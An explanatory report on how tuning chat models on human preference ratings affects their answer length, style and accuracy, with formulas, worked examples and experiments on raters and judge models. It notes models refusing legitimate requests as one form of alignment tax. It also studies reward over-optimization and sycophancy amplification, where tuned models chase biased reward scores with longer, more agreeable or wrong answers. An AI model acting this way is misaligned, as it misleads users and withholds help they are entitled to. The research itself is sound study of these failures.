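# How tuning chat models on human preference ratings affects their length, style and accuracy

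## How chat models are tuned on human ratings, and what "alignment tax" means

Chat models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini begin as base models, which are programs trained on an enormous collection of web pages and books to predict the next piece of a text. Base models don't answer questions reliably, so companies train them further, a process called chat-tuning. Its two classic parts are instruction tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and preference tuning, which trains it on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had trained the model with RLHF, and most leading chat models since then have used some version of it.

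Critics object that raters reward visible features, so a longer, friendlier answer with headings and bullet points may win a comparison without being more accurate. A model trained on such comparisons may learn that length and style, and may even lose abilities it had before. Researchers call this loss of abilities an alignment tax.

### From base model to assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, shows how Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then adds a paragraph of mostly irrelevant text like that found on web pages, covering the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI made from a Llama 3.1 base, answers in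 two sentences that Bush was the president and that he served two terms, from 2001 to 2009.

The first step is instruction tuning, in which people or stronger models write good answers to a set of prompts and the base model is trained to predict those answers word by word. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step when it built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Tülu 3 was trained on about a million examples, most of them machine-written. After this step, the model answers the question and stops.

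Next, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a paid labeler says which is better. Suppose one answer is "George W. Bush." and the other is the two-sentence version with the dates, and both are correct. If the labeler picks the second, the dataset records that choice but usually not the reason for it. In a later chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be preferred to the other, so a pair still goes into training even when both answers are wrong.

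Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank answers to prompts, four to nine at a time. This gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, across 33,000 prompts. Any two contractors agreed on 72.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so their choices contain a real signal but also a good deal of taste and error.

A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It is a language model with its output layer changed so that it returns a single number, the score r, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for turning wins and losses into strengths, links scores to choices:

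P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The chance that A wins depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the answers people chose score higher as often as possible. The formula has no term for accuracy, so accuracy raises the score only as far as the labelers noticed it and voted for it. If they regularly prefer the answer with the dates, the dates raise the score too.

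Researchers can use the same formula to score whole models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) fitted scores to about 6,000 head-to-head comparisons that contractors made between Anthropic's models. The scores rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the contractors' training and their incentive to finish quickly.

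In RLHF proper, the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human reads these answers. To keep the process in check, the objective subtracts a penalty from each score:

r − β × log(probability of the answer under the tuned model / its probability under the starting model)

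Averaged over many answers, the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model has moved from the starting model. The KL penalty lowers the score of an answer that the tuned model gives much more often than the starting model did, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training text, and without the penalty the tuned model may end up giving only a few high-scoring answers.

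In their exact solution to this trade-off, the ideal tuned model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). In the Bush example, suppose the starting model gives the short and the long answer equally often, and the long one scores 1 point higher because 73% of labelers prefer it. With β at 1, the ideal tuned model gives the long answer 73% of the time, matching the labelers. With a weaker penalty, such as β at 0.1, it gives the long answer more than 99.9% of the time.

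Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same solution but rearranges it to express the scores in terms of the model. The score r equals β × log(tuned probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores, so the prompt term cancels. This leaves a formula for people's choices in terms of those two probabilities, so DPO can train the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute, but it learns from the same choices through the same formula, so labelers' preference for longer answers can get into the model with either method.

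### Preference tuning in 2026, and the length of the working

Most of the new ability in mathematics and coding no longer comes from preference tuning. Lambert identifies the main innovation as verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer instead of a person rating it, for example by running tests on the code or comparing the final number with the answer key. For the Bush prompt, such a program might return 1 if the answer contains the right name and 0 if it doesn't, so the short and long answers would score the same.

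Labs combine preference training and training with verifiable rewards in different orders. Tülu 3 went through instruction tuning, then training on roughly a million preference pairs, and finally training with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. Lambert writes that the preference stage "substantially boosts the chattiness" of the model, meaning its results on chat contests such as Arena, and that it also improved other skills. The Chinese company DeepSeek put long training on checkable reasoning problems near the start of its recipe for R1 and mixed in reward models of human preference only at the end. Several 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models, nine for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which then serve as teachers for a single final model.

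The difference between a 2026 chat model and its base model reflects every training stage after pretraining, and a gain from verifiable rewards can easily hide a loss from preference tuning. Isolating the effect of the ratings requires comparing the same model just before and just after the preference stage.

Training on checkable problems has also lengthened a second kind of text, the often long working that a reasoning model writes out before its answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a 32-billion-parameter model, asked for a Spanish swear word, produced more than 700 words of working and a four-sentence answer. A preference for long answers does not explain the length of that working. Lambert describes how base models learn to write out long reasoning from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the reward depends on whether the result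 is right. The complaint about preference tuning concerns the visible answer, and a count of all the text a model produces would mix the answer with the working.

### What "alignment tax" means

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the alignment tax, which they described as a general worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. They tested the effect of a prompt rather than of tuning on ratings, comparing scores on each task with and without it. The prompt was 4,600 words long and contained fourteen example conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the small models did worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On a language test, models of every size did slightly worse. Askell and colleagues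 warned that heavier interventions might reduce performance more.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the term to RLHF a few months later, when their method lowered GPT-3's scores on some public tests of reading and translation. People still use "alignment tax" in their sense, to mean that the tuning makes a model worse at tasks one cares about.

Most researchers measure the alignment tax by subtracting a model's score after tuning from its score before. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, use the average score on five benchmarks. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses only reasoning scores and sets the tax at zero if the score holds or rises. Others use the term more loosely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, counts lost creativity as well as lost factual recall. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds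 that studies of the alignment tax measure different things, and recommends measuring safety, fit to preferences and task performance together instead of assuming that a loss must occur.

A loss of benchmark points is hard to express in money. In a blog post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led the safety team at OpenAI, proposed measuring the tax instead by the extra computation the tuned model needs at run time to match the untuned model's performance. If the untuned model solves a certain share of problems in one attempt each, and the tuned model matches it only by making two attempts at each and keeping the better one ("best-of-2"), the tuned model uses twice the computation and the tax is 100%. Leike also says, mistakenly, that best-of-4 on a tenth of tasks makes a 40% tax. A reader of *Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, on the forum LessWrong,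 worked out that four attempts on 10% of tasks and one on the rest come to 130% of the original computation, so the tax is 30%.

The measure shows whether a loss is easy to undo, but it assumes that something can pick out the better attempt. A unit test can do that for code, but essays might have to be judged by a reward model, with whatever biases it learned from its raters. The tax can also be negative. Leike thought it was clearly negative for ordinary usefulness, since base models are so awkward to use that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT.

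Some alignment taxes come from teaching a model to refuse. Leike's post gives the simple example of a model that turns down legitimate requests it could have met. Huang and colleagues found a worse one when they trained a reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a short stock thought and a refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. When the safety examples contained long reasoning instead, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, though 30.8% of answers were still harmful. This report is about the tax that comes from training a model to give answers people prefer, and the experiment is not evidence of that tax because no rater chose between answers.

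In practice the two can overlap, because people also rate answers for harmlessness. Kim and colleagues ran DPO on a public set of human comparisons with separate halves for helpfulness and harmlessness. Tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the helpfulness half lowered its benchmark average from 76.86 to 71.51, and tuning it on the harmlessness half lowered the average to 71.44. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 2.3 and 1.5 points, respectively. Both models had already been through chat-tuning, so these figures measure the loss from further tuning.

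The same experiments link the loss to length. Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs into fifths by the difference in length between the winner and the loser, regardless of which was longer, and tuned the Llama model on each fifth. The model lost 0.38 points when tuned on the pairs closest in length and 2.19 when tuned on those furthest apart, while the gain in predicting human preferences was about the same. The loss did not rise steadily across the fifths in between, and the result comes from one model. It also doesn't show that the tuned models wrote longer answers, since the shorter answer had won in some of the uneven pairs.

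### Three claims to keep apart

The criticism of preference tuning runs together three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

The first claim is that preference tuning makes the visible answer longer. The baseline has to be the instruction-tuned model, because the base model produced far more text than the chat model on the Bush prompt. If answers to the same prompts get longer during preference tuning, that supports the claim. If their length doesn't change, or if further training without ratings lengthens them just as much, that is evidence against ratings as the cause.

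The second is that the longer answers are no more correct. Someone has to check this against an answer key, a test or an expert's knowledge, because the votes themselves are in doubt. A rising win rate with flat or falling accuracy supports the claim. Accuracy that rises with length counts against it, especially if shortening the answers removes the gain. Counting correct statements can be misleading. The dates of Bush's two terms add true statements to the longer answer, but they don't make it a better answer to the question.

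The third claim, that the tuned model is less capable, requires evidence of tasks that the model could do before the preference stage but cannot do after it. A lower benchmark score is weak evidence of this until someone has tried other prompts and several attempts. If the model gives the right answer on a second try, or when asked for a different format, it still has the ability, and the tuning has changed how it usually responds. If no reasonable number of attempts recovers the ability, that is much stronger evidence of a loss. Scores that hold steady or improve across the preference stage are evidence against the claim, at least for the abilities those benchmarks test.

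## Theory: why chasing ratings can lengthen answers and lower accuracy

The trade-off between the reward model's score and the KL penalty has an exact solution, so we can calculate how much a given preference for length would change a model's answers.

### The formula

For each prompt x, RLHF looks for the tuned model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

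Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y, the average runs over the tuned model's answers, and β is the strength of the KL penalty, as before. The starting model, usually the instruction-tuned one, is π₀. The best tuned model, π*, gives each answer the probability

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The numerator is the answer's starting probability times exp(r/β). Z(x) is the sum of that product over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

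Rafailov and colleagues prove this by rewriting the objective as β × log Z(x) minus β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* maximizes the objective.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because the sum covers every possible text. It cancels, however, when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the comparison as a sum:

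log(new odds of A over B) = log(old odds of A over B) + (r_A − r_B)/β

### A worked example

Suppose the starting model gives only two answers to some prompt. The short one is correct, has a quality of 1.0 and is 100 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process and generate). The long one is wrong, has a quality of 0.6 and is 400 tokens long. The reward model measures quality correctly but adds 0.2 for every 100 tokens, so the short answer scores 1.2 and the long one 1.4.

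The starting model gives the short answer 80% of the time and the long answer 20% of the time, so the odds of the long answer are 0.25. With β at 0.1, the long answer's score lead of 0.2 multiplies those odds by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The odds rise to 1.85, which makes the long answer about 65% of outputs. The average score rises from 1.24 to 1.33 and the average length from 160 to 295 tokens, while the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 35%.

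Before tuning, 20% of answers are long and wrong. The table shows the share after tuning, which depends heavily on β and the length bonus.

| β | No length bonus | 0.1 per 100 tokens | 0.2 per 100 tokens | 0.3 per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 18% | 23% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 13% | 40% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 8% | 65% | 97% |
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | 3% | 93% | over 99.9% |

At a bonus of about 0.13, the 300 extra tokens exactly make up for the lower quality, so tuning changes nothing. A weaker penalty makes the model more accurate when the bonus is below that value and less accurate when it is above.

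A length bonus always favors long answers, but it lowers accuracy only where the long answer is worse. If the two quality values were swapped, making the long answer the correct one, tuning with β at 0.1 would raise its share to 93% without a bonus and to over 99.9% with a bonus of 0.2.

### How a small bias becomes a large one

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.2 means that labelers choose the long answer only 55% of the time. If the starting model gave both answers equally often, tuning with β at 0.1 would raise the long one to 88% of outputs. Tuning multiplies the starting odds by the labelers' odds raised to the power 1/β, here 10.

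The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically, and do equally well on a ranking test, yet produce different tuned models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, recommends a β between 0.05 and 0.3 for most settings. In the worked example, raising β from 0.05 to 0.3 cuts the share of long answers from 93% to 33%. The guide also advises lowering β to reduce the alignment tax, but in this example that would have the opposite effect.

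*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version that covers any trait of an answer, such as its length or its agreement with the user. Under the exact formula, tuning makes a trait more common when the trait and exp(r/β) have a positive covariance among the starting model's answers. When the penalty is strong (large β), the direction of the change depends on whether answers with the trait score higher on average. When it is weak (small β), a few rare answers with very high scores can determine whether the trait becomes more or less common.

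The shift also depends on how often the starting model gave the long, wrong answer. If it had done so once in 1,000 times, the same bonus and the same β of 0.1 would have raised the rate only to about 7 in 1,000. Tuning on biased ratings should therefore do the most harm on questions where the starting model already gave both right and wrong answers fairly often.

Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then sampled several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n. With more samples, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the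 others. The result supports the mechanism for sycophancy, but the researchers didn't test it for length.

### Why a reward model might pay for length

A reward model may learn to favor long answers because raters like them, but it can also do so when raters don't care about length. If raters always choose the more informative answer, and that answer is usually longer, length will predict their choices. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that when 80% of winning answers are the longer ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always picking the longer answer.

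They also prove that it isn't always possible to tell from preference data whether a feature like length causes people's choices or merely accompanies the real cause. In their proof, length and quality rise and fall together exactly. A score based on quality then fits the data no better than one based on length, or on any suitably weighted mix of the two, and collecting more pairs of the same kind wouldn't change that.

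In real data, length and quality never match perfectly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions for inferring what causes people's preferences from preference data. One is that every combination of features must occur, including long bad answers and short good ones. When features are strongly correlated, their effects are hard to separate without a lot of data.

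Raters' tastes must also be unrelated to which answers they see. This condition can fail when people rate answers to their own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive long answers full of jargon, and prefer them for professional reasons. A reward model trained on those ratings might favor the same style for everyone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions in data collection. For length, that would mean deliberately varying how long answers are while keeping their content fixed.

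Experiments with simulated robots show that training on a reward model can produce poor performance even when the model's labels contain no bias. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on about 52,000 comparisons, using the true reward to choose every winner. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. The reward model picked the better of two attempts 97.6% of the time on test data, but a robot trained on it fed the person in only 60% of trials, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

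In nearly all the example attempts, the spoon approached from the front, so moving it further toward the head had worked as well as moving it closer to the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. A reward model trained on examples where length and quality rise together could make the same mistake, scoring longer answers higher even when they are no better.

### Over-optimization

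The spoon is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RLHF this leads to over-optimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimized model earns higher scores even on new prompts, so testing it with the same reward model won't reveal the problem.

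Adding a third answer to the worked example produces this rise and fall. Suppose the starting model gives a 100-token, off-topic answer of quality 0 50% of the time, the short correct answer 40% of the time, and the long wrong answer 10% of the time. The length bonus is still 0.2.

| β | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 0.84 |
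| 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 1.39 | 0.63 |

At first, tuning mostly removes off-topic answers, which the reward model rightly scores low. As the penalty weakens further, long wrong answers replace short correct ones. Even in the bottom row of the table, the model is better than it was before tuning, so a user comparing the two would see an improvement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as true, or "gold", quality. They also used this gold model to label the comparisons that trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model and scored its answers with both the smaller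 model and the gold model. The smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

Two simple curves fitted the gold score R. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they were:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

The constant a reflects the early gain, and b reflects how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose that curve using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then checked it on up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher.

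In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like stopping the training early. It kept the model closer to its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that point, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. Such a penalty limits the damage from a biased reward but doesn't correct the bias.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, and the reward model may go on rewarding length past the point where it helps. They add that in other InstructGPT experiments, optimized models did write very long answers where a short one would have been better. Random noise in the reward model cannot easily explain the fall, because under their assumptions noise would only slow the rise in true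 quality relative to the score.

The main limitation is that the gold standard was itself a reward model trained on labelers' choices. If those labelers overrated long answers, the gold scores for long answers were probably too high as well. The experiment shows what happens when a model exploits the gap between two reward models, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the gap between people's ratings and what they really want.

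More comparisons help, but slowly. According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The formula fitted the paper's experiments well, though these again used a large reward model in place of people. It models labels as true preferences plus random noise, so it doesn't account for a bias that most labelers share, and extra labels wouldn't average it away.

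DPO also over-optimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Smaller models, and models with a tighter limit on KL divergence, relied more on simple features such as length. A strong KL penalty may therefore not reliably protect against length bias.

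### Two ways to lose ability

In all these examples, accuracy falls because the reward favors something other than accuracy. Tuning can also overwrite skills that it doesn't exercise, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model's skills share the same weights, so a change that improves its chat answers may damage its translation, even if every rating is right.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied forgetting by teaching a 3-billion-parameter model new tasks in mathematics, science and tool use. Some copies learned from example answers and others by reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. The researchers then tested older skills on six benchmarks. Among copies that performed similarly on the new task, those trained on examples had forgotten much more.

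The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, which tends to keep it close to the starting model. Training on answers written by others can move it much further. The training method mattered less than the divergence. In a small image-recognition experiment, training on examples chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. By this reasoning, DPO on a fixed set of other models' answers should cause more forgetting than RLHF. However, the rewards in these experiments were accurate, so they didn't test what happens when reinforcement learning trains a model on a biased reward.

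The two problems should produce different errors. With a misdirected reward, the errors follow the reward's bias, toward answers that are too long or too agreeable, and they appear on the kinds of prompt used in tuning. The reward model's score rises while accuracy against an answer key falls. The model can often still produce the right answer. In the two-answer example with β at 0.1, ten attempts would include the correct answer about 99% of the time, and asking for a short answer might be enough to get it.

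Overwriting should cause failures on tasks far from the tuning data, without particularly favoring long or flattering answers. Extra attempts and better prompts should help much less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests checking whether the base model can do the failed task, then whether careful prompting or a few worked examples restore the ability in the tuned model.

These tests can mislead when optimization is very strong. With β at 0.02, the two-answer model would give the correct answer only about once in 5,500 attempts, even though nothing has overwritten its knowledge. Benchmark scores alone don't show which of the two causes is responsible, so either could explain the losses that Kim and colleagues found after DPO.

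The two problems also need different remedies. Developers can address a misdirected reward with better ratings, a reward model that doesn't favor length, or verifiable rewards, but more careful rating wouldn't prevent overwriting. To limit overwriting, they can mix old tasks into the training, which would leave the length bonus in place, or keep the model closer to its starting point. A stronger KL penalty may reduce both kinds of loss, so an improvement from it doesn't show which problem was responsible.

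### How large are the effects?

Theory can predict the direction of a change but not its size without measurements. The 0.2 bonus in the worked example is invented. For a real model, we would need to measure how much the reward model raises the score of a longer answer of equal quality, how often the model's longer answers are wrong, and how likely it was to give them before tuning. All of these vary from prompt to prompt, and real training only approximates the formula.

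Lamparth and colleagues note that models tuned with either RLHF or DPO tend to become wordy, and that penalizing length can lead training to favor another feature instead, such as a confident tone. The formula alone doesn't determine how much longer the answers will get, or whether they will be less accurate.

The amount of forgetting is also hard to predict. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' small image-recognition experiment, but 71% in their language models. The researchers don't yet fully understand why the relationship holds, and a developer can't tell from an average over six benchmarks which skill will suffer.

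## Experiments on raters: do people and judge models reward length and style over correctness?

Researchers measure how much real raters reward length by varying an answer's length, wording or accuracy and seeing how the ratings change.

### Planted errors and short answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and corrected them by hand where needed. Some versions were accurate, some contained factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes but no factual errors. Each kind came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

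On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, 377 crowd workers judged 5,280 pairs of answers. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts judged a sample of 200 pairs. All 20 held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the questions' subjects. GPT-4 and Claude-1 also served as LLM judges, which are language models that stand in for human raters.

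Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the form of Bradley–Terry scores used in chess. Every version starts at 1,000, and a version rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time against it, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Judge | Correct, long | Correct, short | About three major errors, long | Bad grammar but no factual errors, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 1091 | 970 | 1025 | 1015 |
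| Experts | 1162 | 1029 | 892 | 1108 |
| GPT-4 | 1482 | 1096 | 861 | 771 |
| Claude-1 | 1320 | 1052 | 979 | 904 |

Crowd workers rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one, by a margin equivalent to winning about 58% of the time. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered their rating of it by 121 points, while adding major errors to a long answer lowered it by only 66. The same changes lowered the experts' ratings by 133 and 270 points. Like the experts, both language models rated the short correct answer above the long one with major errors, but bad grammar lowered their ratings more than major errors did.

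Careless clicking would pull every score toward 1,000, and the crowd's scores do cluster there. The crowd's agreement with the experts was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Carelessness may therefore explain why the crowd penalized errors so little. But it can't explain why the crowd scored the short form below the long form for all six kinds of answer, as the experts and the language models also did.

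A rater can reward a wrong answer because they missed the error, or because they noticed it but cared more about something else. Wu and Aji got some evidence about which happens by asking raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Even on accuracy, crowd raters scored short answers with major errors almost the same as short correct ones (955 and 963), so they had mostly missed the errors.

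In its overall verdicts, GPT-4 rated a long answer with several minor errors above the short correct answer, 1206 to 1096. When asked only about accuracy, it rated the short correct answer higher, 1158 to 993. GPT-4 could detect many of the errors, but it gave them less weight than length in the overall verdict. It therefore needed different instructions, whereas more careful fact-checking would help the crowd.

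### Confident wording

Tone can also affect whether people notice an error. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five chat models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty, and also varied how complex the language was. Crowd workers then checked the answers for errors and were told to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. The study collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers, including ratings of quality and tone from separate groups of workers.

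The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. They left out answers in which the model refused to respond.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd raters thought the authoritative answers were the most accurate, while the researchers found them the least accurate. The crowd raters found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in authoritative ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

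The 300 checked answers covered five styles, about 60 each, so the differences between the researchers' own rates reflect only a handful of answers. The researchers also acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The gap between their rates and the crowd's is much larger and appears in every style.

Assertive answers also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, since better answers may sound more confident. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality rating. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence about RLHF, because the models differed in other ways too.

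An earlier part of the study measured how much each kind of error lowers a text's overall rating. One group of crowd workers rated 900 texts from 1 to 5, and another group marked the errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, and the workers agreed least about those.

The workers also marked an answer as less factual when it belonged to a different question, even though they had been instructed to judge its facts separately. Their bad general impression of the answer had affected their judgment of its facts. If good impressions have the same effect, workers would rate a pleasant answer as more accurate than it is.

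People don't want unlimited length, however. In the same data, quality ratings rose with length only until repetition became a problem.

### Language models as judges

Developers now often use LLM judges to label preference data and score chat models because they are much cheaper than people. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) used one small model to generate 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, then had GPT-4 compare the answers in pairs. When one answer was much longer than the other, GPT-4 almost always chose it. The researchers point out that the longer answers may have been better.

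They therefore compared GPT-4's verdicts with human choices in a public dataset. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. On the researchers' measure of this imbalance, where zero means no difference, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. People in the dataset also tended to choose longer answers. The measure captures only how much more the judge favors length than people do, so GPT-4 would score zero if both overrated length equally.

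Formatting is easier to isolate than length because researchers can remove it without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected answers with a feature such as bold text and made a copy of each without it. An unbiased judge should choose each version about half the time. When GPT-4 Turbo judged 200 pairs per feature, the formatted version won 89.5% of the time for bold text, 87.25% for links, 86.75% for emojis and 75.75% for lists, counting ties as half a win.

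The six open preference models in the test varied much more. Five favored bold text, at rates from 77.5% to 99.25%. The rates for emojis ranged from 15% to 97.25%. One reward model had been retrained to remove other biases, and its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a small amount of data can create such a preference. They trained a reward model on comparisons without bold text, and it chose the bold version 57.5% of the time. Then they added pairs that differed only in bold text, with the bold version always winning. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model chose bold 88% of the time. The same share of pairs favoring lists raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. A weak but consistent habit among raters could therefore have a large effect on a reward model.

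These tests held the content fixed, so they don't show how judges trade style against accuracy. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested that with Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. They took the answers of one small chat model and altered all of them in the same way, then measured how much of its score it lost:

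| Change to every answer | Share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge, GPT-4o mini, lowered scores almost five times as much for brevity as for a false statement. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers changed only one fact per answer but compressed the whole text. A user might also reasonably reject an obnoxious answer. Still, if the score is meant to reflect accuracy, a wrong fact in every answer should lower a model's score by more than 13%.

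Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to score style, correctness and other qualities separately. Across the models tested, the style score had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score. This is limited evidence that the judges favored style over correctness, because the correctness score also correlated strongly with the overall score, at 0.88. Each judge also gave all its scores in one reply, so a general impression may have influenced every one of them.

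The researchers conclude that judges' preferences don't correlate with concrete measures of ability. They compared rankings of eight leading models on four benchmarks. LiveBench and HELM, which grade answers against a key, had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. Their correlations with Arena-Hard, which uses a judge model, were only 0.51 and 0.40. With eight models, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one, so their conclusion is too strong.

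In a more informative before-and-after test, they ran DPO on three instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, using preference data labeled by GPT-4. The judge's Arena-Hard scores rose by 4.6 to 22.8 points, while accuracy on world-knowledge tests fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Safety scores rose in all three cases, and instruction following rose in two. The test covers only one small base model and one preference dataset.

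### The mixed picture in 2026

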